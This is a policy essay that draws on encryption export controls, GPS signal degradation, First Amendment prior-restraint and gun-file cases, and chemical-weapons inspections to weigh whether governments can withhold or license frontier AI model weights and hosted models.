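Export controls have been in force for four years, and Moonshot's open-weight model still matched Anthropic's June model on three hacking tests in November. Critics may take this as proof that chip controls don't work, while supporters may answer that Moonshot would have published its model in June without them. The result alone doesn't show who is right, because Moonshot could have used smuggled chips, rented ones, legal ones, distillation or better algorithms.

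Prices would be more informative. If a restricted chip cost twice as much in Shenzhen as in California, it would evidently be hard to get there, and smugglers would be charging extra to supply it. If the prices were about the same, the control would probably be having little effect, however many arrests were made. Rental prices matter too, because a developer who can rent chips cheaply has no reason to smuggle them.

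The keepers of a chip register could also check whether the chips unaccounted for were enough for a frontier training run. They would start with the number that factories had shipped, then subtract those that inspectors had found in known data centres and those that owners had scrapped. They could be reassured by a remainder of 2,000 chips, but not by one of 100,000. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for factories and data centres missing from the register.

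The most useful evidence about a dangerous capability would be the least compute needed to train a model that has it. Evaluators could choose a test, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, and record each year the least compute used to train a model that passed. They would have to record models that learned from a stronger one separately. If independently trained models needed 10²⁶ operations one year and almost as many the next, guarding large clusters would delay the capability's spread considerably. If the figure fell to 10²⁴, 290 chips could do the training in 100 days, and governments would have to rely on keeping the weights of stronger models secret and on defences that work no matter who has the model.

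## Can software be withheld? Encryption, satellite navigation and model weights

If dangerous capabilities come to need fewer chips, governments will have to rely more on keeping the weights of strong models from people who would misuse them. The closest precedent is the United States' control of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. This software, like model weights, is stored in files, and the government tightly restricted its export until 2000. Encryption could not cause mass destruction, but the government feared it would be unable to eavesdrop on foreigners who used it.

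### Encryption on the munitions list

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment worked for governments, so American officials put it on the US Munitions List with missiles and tanks. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), the State Department had to license each export sale, the seller had to name the final customer, and officials could refuse a license even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, was much less strict. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that the department had to decide within 120 days and consider foreign competition.

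By the early 1990s software companies wanted encryption in ordinary office products, which they sold through shops and resellers to customers they couldn't name. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the industry on a compromise that let products using approved methods with keys of no more than 40 bits go through the Commerce Department. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it probably came from political bargaining.

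### What forty bits were worth

A key is a string of bits, which are ones and zeros. If the encryption method has no flaws, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one makes the message readable. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and therefore doubles the work.

In July 1998 a purpose-built machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, according to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*. At that speed, trying every key would take:

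| Key length | Where people used it | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software approved for export from 1992 | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES, the US government's standard since 1977 | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 80 bits | The government's Clipper chip | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | The American edition of the Netscape browser | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

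The civil-liberties group EFF spent less than $250,000 on a machine to refute official claims that breaking DES encryption would take months and networks of computers worth millions. The machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The decoded message was "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". EFF published the machine's design only as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules.

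Ordinary computers had broken 40-bit keys well before that. The National Research Council describes how Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations in 1995 to read a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. The search for the key took eight days. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer.

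Even so, Diffie and Landau think widespread 40-bit encryption would have been a serious problem for the NSA. An agency that scans vast numbers of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one, so it can't spend even 12 seconds decrypting it. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption itself marks them as interesting. So the NSA benefited as much from encryption being rare as from its being weak.

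### A free program and a chip with a spare key

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

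Meanwhile MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program. Diffie and Landau note that the government never challenged the implied claim that the Constitution protected the book, though officials still insisted they could control the same text on a disk. Courts later considered whether code was speech.

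In 1993 the government tried to offer people strong encryption that it could still decrypt. Its Clipper chip, intended mainly for telephones, used 80-bit keys, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a spare key to each chip. When a call began, the chip sent a block of data that would let police with a warrant identify the chip and recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct.

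Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. A user could feed random blocks to the chip until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The chip would then encrypt normally, but the block would be useless to the police. Few people would wait 42 minutes to make a phone call, but the delay would hardly matter for email or stored files. The flaw was embarrassing, but it probably wasn't the main reason Clipper failed. Customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to buy an encryption chip when the American government kept a key to it.

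### How the controls ended

In 1996 the National Research Council's panel, many of whose members were former officials, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The Clinton administration did not accept this at once. At the end of the year it moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control, along with some of the State Department staff who had been refusing the licences. The Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption for a transitional period, but only if they promised to develop products with a spare key that the authorities could obtain.

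The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost practically nothing extra. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration announced that it would change the rules itself.

The new rules took effect in January 2000. Key length mattered much less, and companies could export most retail products after a single review. Programmers who posted free source code only had to notify the government. The rules remained stricter for sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protected large communications networks, the main targets of American eavesdropping. Diffie and Landau attribute the loosening partly to online commerce, which needed encryption, and partly to open-source software. Export control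 relied on having a manufacturer whom officials could hold responsible, but loose groups of volunteers in several countries were now writing programs.

### What the delay was worth

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they would eventually lose much of their ability to listen in, and that export controls were meant to delay this. Licensing also gave the agencies useful information, because any company that wanted to export a product had to show them how it worked. Diffie and Landau opposed the policy but judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

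The council also thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American firms made more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and very few foreign companies sold office software with encryption built in. Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products around the world by March 1996, many of them foreign. But most were separate programs that busy people didn't bother to use, and some were poor. One British product let users choose a key a single character long. (American software was not necessarily better. An amateur got into the "protected" files of four out of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.)

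It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, and most of them didn't use it either. The council thought the export rules and a general lack of interest in security had probably both contributed. Outsiders also can't judge how useful the delay was, because the agencies don't publish what they learned from messages that would otherwise have been unreadable.

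Some of the harm from export controls on encryption is easier to see. Making both a strong version of a program for Americans and a weak one for export was expensive, so companies often sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but the version on its website had to be weak because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the weak version because it was more convenient. One multinational company could not easily encrypt the files in its Chinese offices because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders broke in and apparently copied the files. Until February 1996, even an American who took a laptop with strong encryption on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence. Officials had taken two years to write the exemption that ended this requirement.

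Estimates of lost sales were much less reliable. The software industry counted $160 million in known losses for 1993, while a trade group said $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

The controls worked best on people who didn't try very hard to get around them. Large countries designed their own encryption, and a determined dissident or criminal could download PGP. This was still a success for the NSA, because it could keep reading everyone else's traffic. Such controls would be much less useful to a government that wants to keep a virus-designing model from terrorists, because the government needs to stop the few people who try hardest.

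### The weak mode that outlived the law

The 1992 deal also limited how two computers could agree on a key, which they must do before they can exchange secret messages. Exportable software had to do this using numbers of no more than 512 bits. These numbers must be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection. Programmers added an "export mode" to web software so that American servers could connect to foreign browsers that had only weak encryption. When the rule ended in 2000, many of them left the mode in.

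Fifteen years later researchers found two ways to abuse export mode. A team from the French institute Inria and Microsoft Research tested how web-encryption programs behaved when messages arrived in the wrong order, and found that several widely used ones, including Apple's Safari browser, would accept a weak export key they had not requested. An attacker who controlled a wireless network could therefore break a server's export key with about $100 of rented computing, then trick a browser and the server into using export mode. The team called the attack FREAK. In March 2015 University of Michigan researchers scanned the internet and found that about 37% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted still offered export mode.

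The Logjam study, published that May, found a related flaw in the web's encryption protocol itself, so even an up-to-date browser gave no protection. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those with secure connections still accepted the export version of another method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

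These figures measure how many sites were exposed, not how many were attacked. The exposed sites included some run by American government agencies, which the rule was never meant to weaken. The designers of the 40-bit compromise expected eavesdroppers to have an advantage over foreigners for a few years, but not that Americans would still be vulnerable in 2015.

### A signal that its owner could blur

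Satellite navigation is a contrasting case from the same decade. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast the time so precisely that a receiver can calculate its position from the signals' delays. The military worried that an enemy could use the civilian signal to guide missiles, so it made the satellites' clocks appear slightly wrong, by amounts that kept changing. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so small clock errors could put a civilian receiver's calculated position off by up to 100 metres. Military receivers held a secret key that let them remove the errors.

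Users found a way round this. A harbour authority could put a receiver on a pier whose exact position it knew. If the satellite signals placed the pier 60 metres out to sea, the authority could calculate the error and radio a correction to nearby ships. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations, so one part of the government was spending money to undo what another part was doing. The corrections also removed errors caused by the atmosphere, so a fishing boat that received them could find its position more accurately than with an unblurred signal alone.

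Blurring the civilian GPS signal sometimes caused problems for the US military itself. During the Gulf War, many soldiers carried civilian receivers because there were too few military ones, so the military switched the blurring off. President Clinton ended it permanently in May 2000, saying the armed forces had shown they could deny the signal in a particular region instead. Civilian receivers everywhere became up to ten times more accurate overnight, without anyone having to install anything.

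The government abandoned its encryption rules four months before it stopped blurring GPS, but the weak export mode survived for 15 years because millions of computers had copies of it. The owner of a service can change a restriction for everyone at once, even if some users find ways around it, whereas each person who holds a copy of a file decides whether to change that copy.

### When a model is a service

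A closed AI model is more like GPS than PGP, because customers use it without holding the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* points out that this fits awkwardly with export law, which assumes that an item moves from one country to another. When a customer in France uses an American model, access to a capability crosses the border rather than an item.

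The Commerce Department treated that access as an export when it forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June 2026. Its order of 12 June required a licence to supply Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

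This showed that a government has much more control over a service than over a file. Officials in the 1990s could not have made PGP unavailable worldwide for three weeks. But as with Netscape's browser, a rule aimed at foreigners also restricted Americans, because the company could not easily treat the two groups differently. The military could distinguish its own GPS users from everyone else because it had issued them keys. An AI company could similarly check passports when customers open accounts, as banks do, but customers would find that intrusive and some would borrow or buy other people's accounts.

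*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable models were available elsewhere. GPS had no equally good rival in the 1990s. If foreign customers can switch to another company's model overnight, withdrawing one service mainly costs its owner money. Distillation also gets around a restriction, but less completely than the harbour's correction signal, which restored the full accuracy of GPS for navigators.

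A closed model also stays a service only as long as nobody steals its weights. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that a single copy of an encryption program taken abroad could be copied without limit. A stolen model can be copied the same way, but each user needs enough chips to run it.

### Why weights may be easier to withhold than encryption

A file of model weights is as easy to copy as PGP but much harder to produce. The encryption rules withheld software that any competent programmer could reproduce alone at home, because the mathematics behind it was public. Arresting the programmer who wrote PGP would not have stopped others from writing similar software. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a state that keeps the weights secret is withholding something most people could not make for themselves.

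This advantage lasts only until another developer publishes a model that is just as good. The situation is then worse than it was with encryption in one respect, because a published hacking model helps attackers as well as defenders. Strong encryption mostly protected the people who adopted it, so its spread made ordinary users safer even as it made the NSA's work harder. The encryption controls ended partly because they mainly hurt defenders, and that argument applies only to some of what an AI model can do.

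### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration included a control on model weights in its rule on AI chips. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted every open-weight model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A company that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them to everyone without one.

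The encryption rules of 2000 were also more lenient with free source code than with products for sale. In both cases officials had a practical excuse, since no licence can retrieve a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. That excuse holds for files already released, but not for new ones, because before publication the owner still has the only copy and a licence requirement could stop it from spreading.

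The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government repealed the control on closed weights without ever enforcing it, so nobody found out how well it would work. Meanwhile, the Trump administration viewed open models favorably. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, opposed export controls on them. In August 2026, open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt even from the government's new voluntary safety reviews (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

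Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects to that exemption. It agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse their developers from reducing risks that closed developers have to reduce. This seems right, and the case is stronger for open models because a developer can't withdraw one if testers find a danger after its release.

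China has also been friendly to open models, but its support is qualified. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster argued in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed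 technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of American practice in June, when Washington restricted access to a hosted model but left published weights alone. The Chinese approach fits the history of encryption and GPS better, because a government can cut off a service if problems appear after it goes on sale, but has to decide about a file before it is released. The exemption for public technology also makes sense, since requiring a licence for something anyone can already download would only burden honest exporters. But the Chinese rule will have the same gap as the American one if "simplified" licensing only means filling in a form, with no real check before a new model's first release.

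Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The best time to control weights is just before publication, and only the developer's own government can do so then. An American licence requirement could have delayed an American open model, but only the Chinese government could have required Moonshot to seek permission before it published its weights in November.

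## Can publication be forbidden? Bomb designs, gun files and model weights

If the best time to control a model's weights is just before publication, officials need the power to refuse permission then. In the United States, the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", may deny them that power. Much depends on whether a file of weights counts as speech, which no court has settled. But American judges have ruled for almost fifty years on whether the government may suppress other dangerous information, including an article about the hydrogen bomb, encryption programs and files for printing guns at home.

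### Why American courts distrust bans in advance

A prior restraint is a legal order or licence rule that stops publication before it happens. American courts dislike it even more than punishment after publication. A jury in a later prosecution can ask what harm the article did, but a government seeking a ban only has to predict harm, and the public can't judge that prediction without reading the article. Censors also have a reason to refuse too often, since an official who approves something dangerous may lose a job, while few people notice a needless refusal. Courts therefore apply a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is invalid, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explains.

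The presumption has exceptions. In 1931 the Supreme Court said a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. Justice Hugo Black, quoted in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, wrote that the press must be free to publish news "without censorship, injunctions, or prior restraints". Two other justices in the majority left open the possibility of a ban if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

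### The hydrogen bomb article

Government information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. But the Atomic Energy Act, which also gives the state its monopoly of nuclear weapons, treats all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as secret "restricted data" until the government releases it. On the government's reading, this applies even to people who have never seen a secret document. A physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own would therefore possess restricted data as soon as she thought of it, and could commit a crime by telling the wrong person.

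The government used this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had used interviews and public sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the technical parts of a draft, and the government went to court. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication, first for a few weeks and then until a trial.

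Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes. Ruling wrongly against the magazine would seriously infringe cherished rights, but ruling wrongly against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The comparison leaves out how likely those effects were. A country that could obtain the materials for a hydrogen bomb would probably have physicists at least as capable as the freelance journalist who wrote the article. If judges considered only the size of the disaster, a government could win every case by describing a large enough one, and some people already forecast that AI could cause human extinction.

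The magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that "the secret is out", as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin summarised it in a later ruling. The main ideas were already public, some of them in reports that the government had mistakenly left on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Warren refused to lift the ban. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher that covered much of the same ground. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government then abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government may silence somebody who worked out a secret without access to it.

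The ban delayed the article by about half a year. Its publication seems to have done little harm, because readers still lacked the plutonium needed to build a bomb, whereas somebody who downloads a hacking model needs only rented chips to run it.

Congress could copy the restricted-data rule for AI, so that any model able to guide a novice through making a virus would be secret as soon as its training ended. But unlike a bomb designer, who knows what she is designing, an AI developer may discover a model's dangerous ability only months later, and would by then have unknowingly broken the law. Such a rule might also cover the research behind the model. Mark and Scher (2025) want legal limits on dangerous AI, but they conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint.

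### Encryption code as speech

Two challenges to the encryption export rules of the 1990s went better for the people who wanted to publish, though less decisively than later accounts often suggest. Both were about source code, the text that programmers write and read. Another program has to translate source code into object code before a computer can run it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* recounts that he described it in a scientific paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. Officials told him he needed an export licence to publish the code. A federal judge found the licence rules unconstitutional in August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and in May 1999 the appeals court for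 the western states agreed by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. It also found that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and that applicants were guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor a review by a judge. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building encryption machines.

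The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas much as musicians use a score. But it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules restricting such posts were valid. The lower court would have had to apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires that a rule serve an important purpose other than suppressing ideas and not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires.

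EFF, which helped Bernstein, cites the encryption cases for the principle that "code is speech". In June 2026 it argued that the export order against Anthropic's models raised the same constitutional concerns. The slogan is partly right, but a licence rule that restricts speech may still be lawful. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that programmers could communicate through source code and object code, but upheld a law against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The law was aimed at what the program made a computer do, which the judges didn't count as speech.

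### Files for printing guns

This distinction is harder to apply to gun files, because they help people make an actual weapon. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, published files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether it needed an export licence, but other websites already had copies.

The company sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case went on. An appeals court refused in September 2016, reasoning that files posted even briefly would stay online forever, while the company would lose only time if it waited and won. The court didn't decide whether the files were speech. The Cato Institute, which supported the company, objected that the judges had given too little weight to the harm of silencing someone while a case is pending. The Supreme Court declined to take the case,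 according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

In 2018 the federal government agreed in a settlement to let the company publish, but a judge in Seattle soon blocked the agreement at the request of several states. Since 2020 the export rules have required a licence to post certain gun files online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. It is easier to publish a description of a gun that a reader would first have to turn into machine instructions.

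New Jersey went further in November 2018, making it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost again in February 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled unanimously in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

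The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the code is used to express something. They rejected the comparison with a musical score, because writing a score can't make anything happen by itself and playing music is always expressive. They observed that robbing a bank might be the best way to teach somebody how to rob one, but that doesn't make the robbery speech. They thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as tools, like a compass, even though they convey information. To decide whether code is covered, a court must look at what sort of code it is, who uses it to communicate with whom, what it is for and what, if anything, it communicates.

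The judges upheld the dismissal because the company had listed many types of file without explaining which ones could program a printer or what a human reader could learn from them, and had turned down a chance to add details. They did not decide that the gun files failed this test. The law didn't even restrict some of the files, such as those about firearms legislation.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. It argues that the files only store information, because a user still needs software, materials and judgement to make a gun. It also says the judges considered function too early. In Junger's case, the court first accepted that code was speech and then asked whether its function justified the restriction. Under the newer ruling, the government has to justify the restriction only if the publisher can first show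 an expressive use.

New Jersey at first declined to reply to the petition, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the justices asked for a reply, according to the docket of the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). Such a request suggests that at least one justice is interested, but the court still rejects most petitions that get one. By early December it had not announced a decision. According to the petition, there have been millions of downloads, so New Jersey may have to rely more on the other half of its law, which forbids unlicensed people to print the guns.

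### Whether weights are speech

Model weights look less like speech than anything in these cases. Programmers don't write weights the way they write source code, and nobody can learn much by reading two trillion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) concludes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are mainly instructions for machines. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not weights.

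The best evidence on the other side is that researchers study weights and publish them. They look for patterns in a model that correspond to particular concepts, alter some of the weights to see what changes, and publish the results for others to check. Cryptographers did something similar with Bernstein's source code. But something can be worth studying without being a statement. The government may regulate the mailing of a virus sample, even if the virologist who receives it can learn a great deal from it.

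But publishing weights is sometimes a way of making an argument. Suppose a researcher claims that a popular method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model only hides it. Posting the model from before and after treatment would let anyone check the claim, and would be more convincing than a paper alone. Under the appeals court's approach in the New Jersey case, the researcher's release has a much stronger claim to protection than a company's release of the same file to attract customers. This is difficult for a regulator because both releases let an attacker do the same things.

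An essay in Lawfare in July 2024 defended a stronger theory, that language models are themselves speech because they model human expression. If courts accepted this, a restriction on a language model would have to pass the strictest test in First Amendment law, which few rules pass. The theory seems to have an implausible result. A model trained on protein sequences would presumably not count as speech, even though it might be more useful for designing a virus than one trained on novels and newspapers.

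*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) focuses on what models produce. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set limits on a model's answers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that nobody is speaking when ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, since its user and everyone at OpenAI may disagree. This does not refute Barthold's point about readers, because people can have a right to read something that no human wrote.

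The right to receive ideas could matter even if weights aren't speech. Ink isn't speech either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A rule that kept a popular model from the public could similarly burden millions of people who use it to write and learn. This is a strong argument against banning open models in general, but a weak one against withholding a single model because it can guide a novice through making a virus, if the public can use dozens of others to write letters or criticise the government.

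### A licence refusal with safeguards

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because such a system could survive a later ruling that weights are speech. The protections would also be worth having if courts ruled the opposite, since officials can abuse the power to license almost anything.

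Courts have already set requirements for licensing speech. PastPaperHero's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* concludes from that case that a licensing scheme needs clear, narrow and objective criteria, a prompt decision, and quick access to effective review. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court also required the censor, rather than the film's distributor, to go to court and prove that a ban is justified.

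Imagine that a company in Ohio wants to publish a model that designs enzymes for washing powder. Government testers find that it also helps novices with several steps in making a dangerous virus, and officials refuse a licence.

If a rule let officials refuse permission "in the interest of national security", the company would have nothing specific to dispute. A clear rule would require them to show that the model had reached the threshold on a listed test, such as raising novices' success rate on certain laboratory tasks by a set amount. The full test might help an attacker, so the company's experts might have to examine it in private.

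The deadline is harder to set. If officials could take as long as they liked, they could suppress a model without ever refusing it. But if missing a deadline meant automatic approval, an understaffed office might let out a model that nobody could recall. A workable compromise would give officials 30 days to decide, then a few more days to ask a judge for a short extension, with the weights staying private until the judge ruled. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the voluntary reviews set up by the executive order of 2 June 2026 also last up to 30 days, though the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

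In court, the government would have to prove that this release would make a difference. If the company showed that an open Chinese model already helped novices just as much, the refusal should fail, because it would deprive washing-powder makers of the enzymes without hindering attackers. Judge Warren gave this argument too little weight in 1979. The government might answer that the Ohio model was easier to use, and the judge would need evidence about that too.

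Finally, the refusal should be no broader than necessary. The company could still publish a paper about its method, sell vetted customers access to the model on its own computers, or publish a version without the virus-related abilities. If removing those abilities worked, the public would lose very little.

These safeguards would have affected the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the decision arbitrary and says it amounted to a licensing regime. EFF complained that the government had singled out one company when other models had similar abilities. With proper safeguards, officials would have had to name the test that Anthropic's models failed and explain why comparable models could stay on sale. A judge would then have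 checked their reasons, which might have been good.

### Where the First Amendment doesn't apply

The First Amendment restrains only American governments. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds most European states, protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints very carefully, but its presumption against them is not as heavy as that of American courts.

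In 1986 English courts stopped two newspapers from reporting allegations in *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer. The courts kept the ban even after the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987 and British travellers could bring copies home. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the ban was acceptable until the American publication, but violated the newspapers' rights after that. A European government might therefore find it easier than the US government would to stop the release of a new model's weights, but the ban might be harder to justify once the same weights were available abroad.

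Neither the First Amendment nor the European Convention binds China. If its government let a company like Moonshot publish a dangerous model, the US government could try to stop Americans from downloading it, but that would raise Barthold's argument about the right to receive ideas again. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. A judge might well distinguish a model that designs viruses from a pamphlet, but a ban on American downloads would not stop an attacker in another country.

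## Can peaceful and hostile uses be told apart? Chemicals and pathogens

A government that wants to stop other countries' developers from releasing dangerous models needs those countries to adopt similar rules, and needs a way to check that they follow them. Checking is hard when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary business. Chemistry and biology are dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and hostile uses, and both support large private industries. Almost every state has nevertheless joined treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, though only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

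### Banning a weapon made of ordinary chemicals

Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts such chemicals by purpose, so it forbids armies to stockpile phosgene as a weapon without closing the factories that use it. Under Article II, toxic chemicals are weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons runs the treaty's inspections.

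The treaty's words about quantity matter because inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a site holds, but can't observe what its owners intend. Phosgene has an obvious use at a plastics factory but not at an artillery depot. Because the treaty defines weapons by purpose, it also covers poisons that its negotiators had never heard of. Its lists didn't include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, but using them as weapons was already illegal when somebody attacked a former Russian spy with one in England in 2018.

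Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that negotiators sorted chemicals by toxicity, past use in war and commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals, including phosgene, in large amounts. Governments must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since a company might adapt the equipment to make weapons.

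At the end of 2024, 80 countries had 5,502 plants to declare, according to OPCW (2025). Routine inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 that were large enough to inspect:

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit them all at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

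The visits found few problems. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and three teams arrived at plants that governments had declared by mistake. Inspectors took samples on only six visits. The record is therefore reassuring but not conclusive about declared factories, and it provides very little evidence about undeclared ones.

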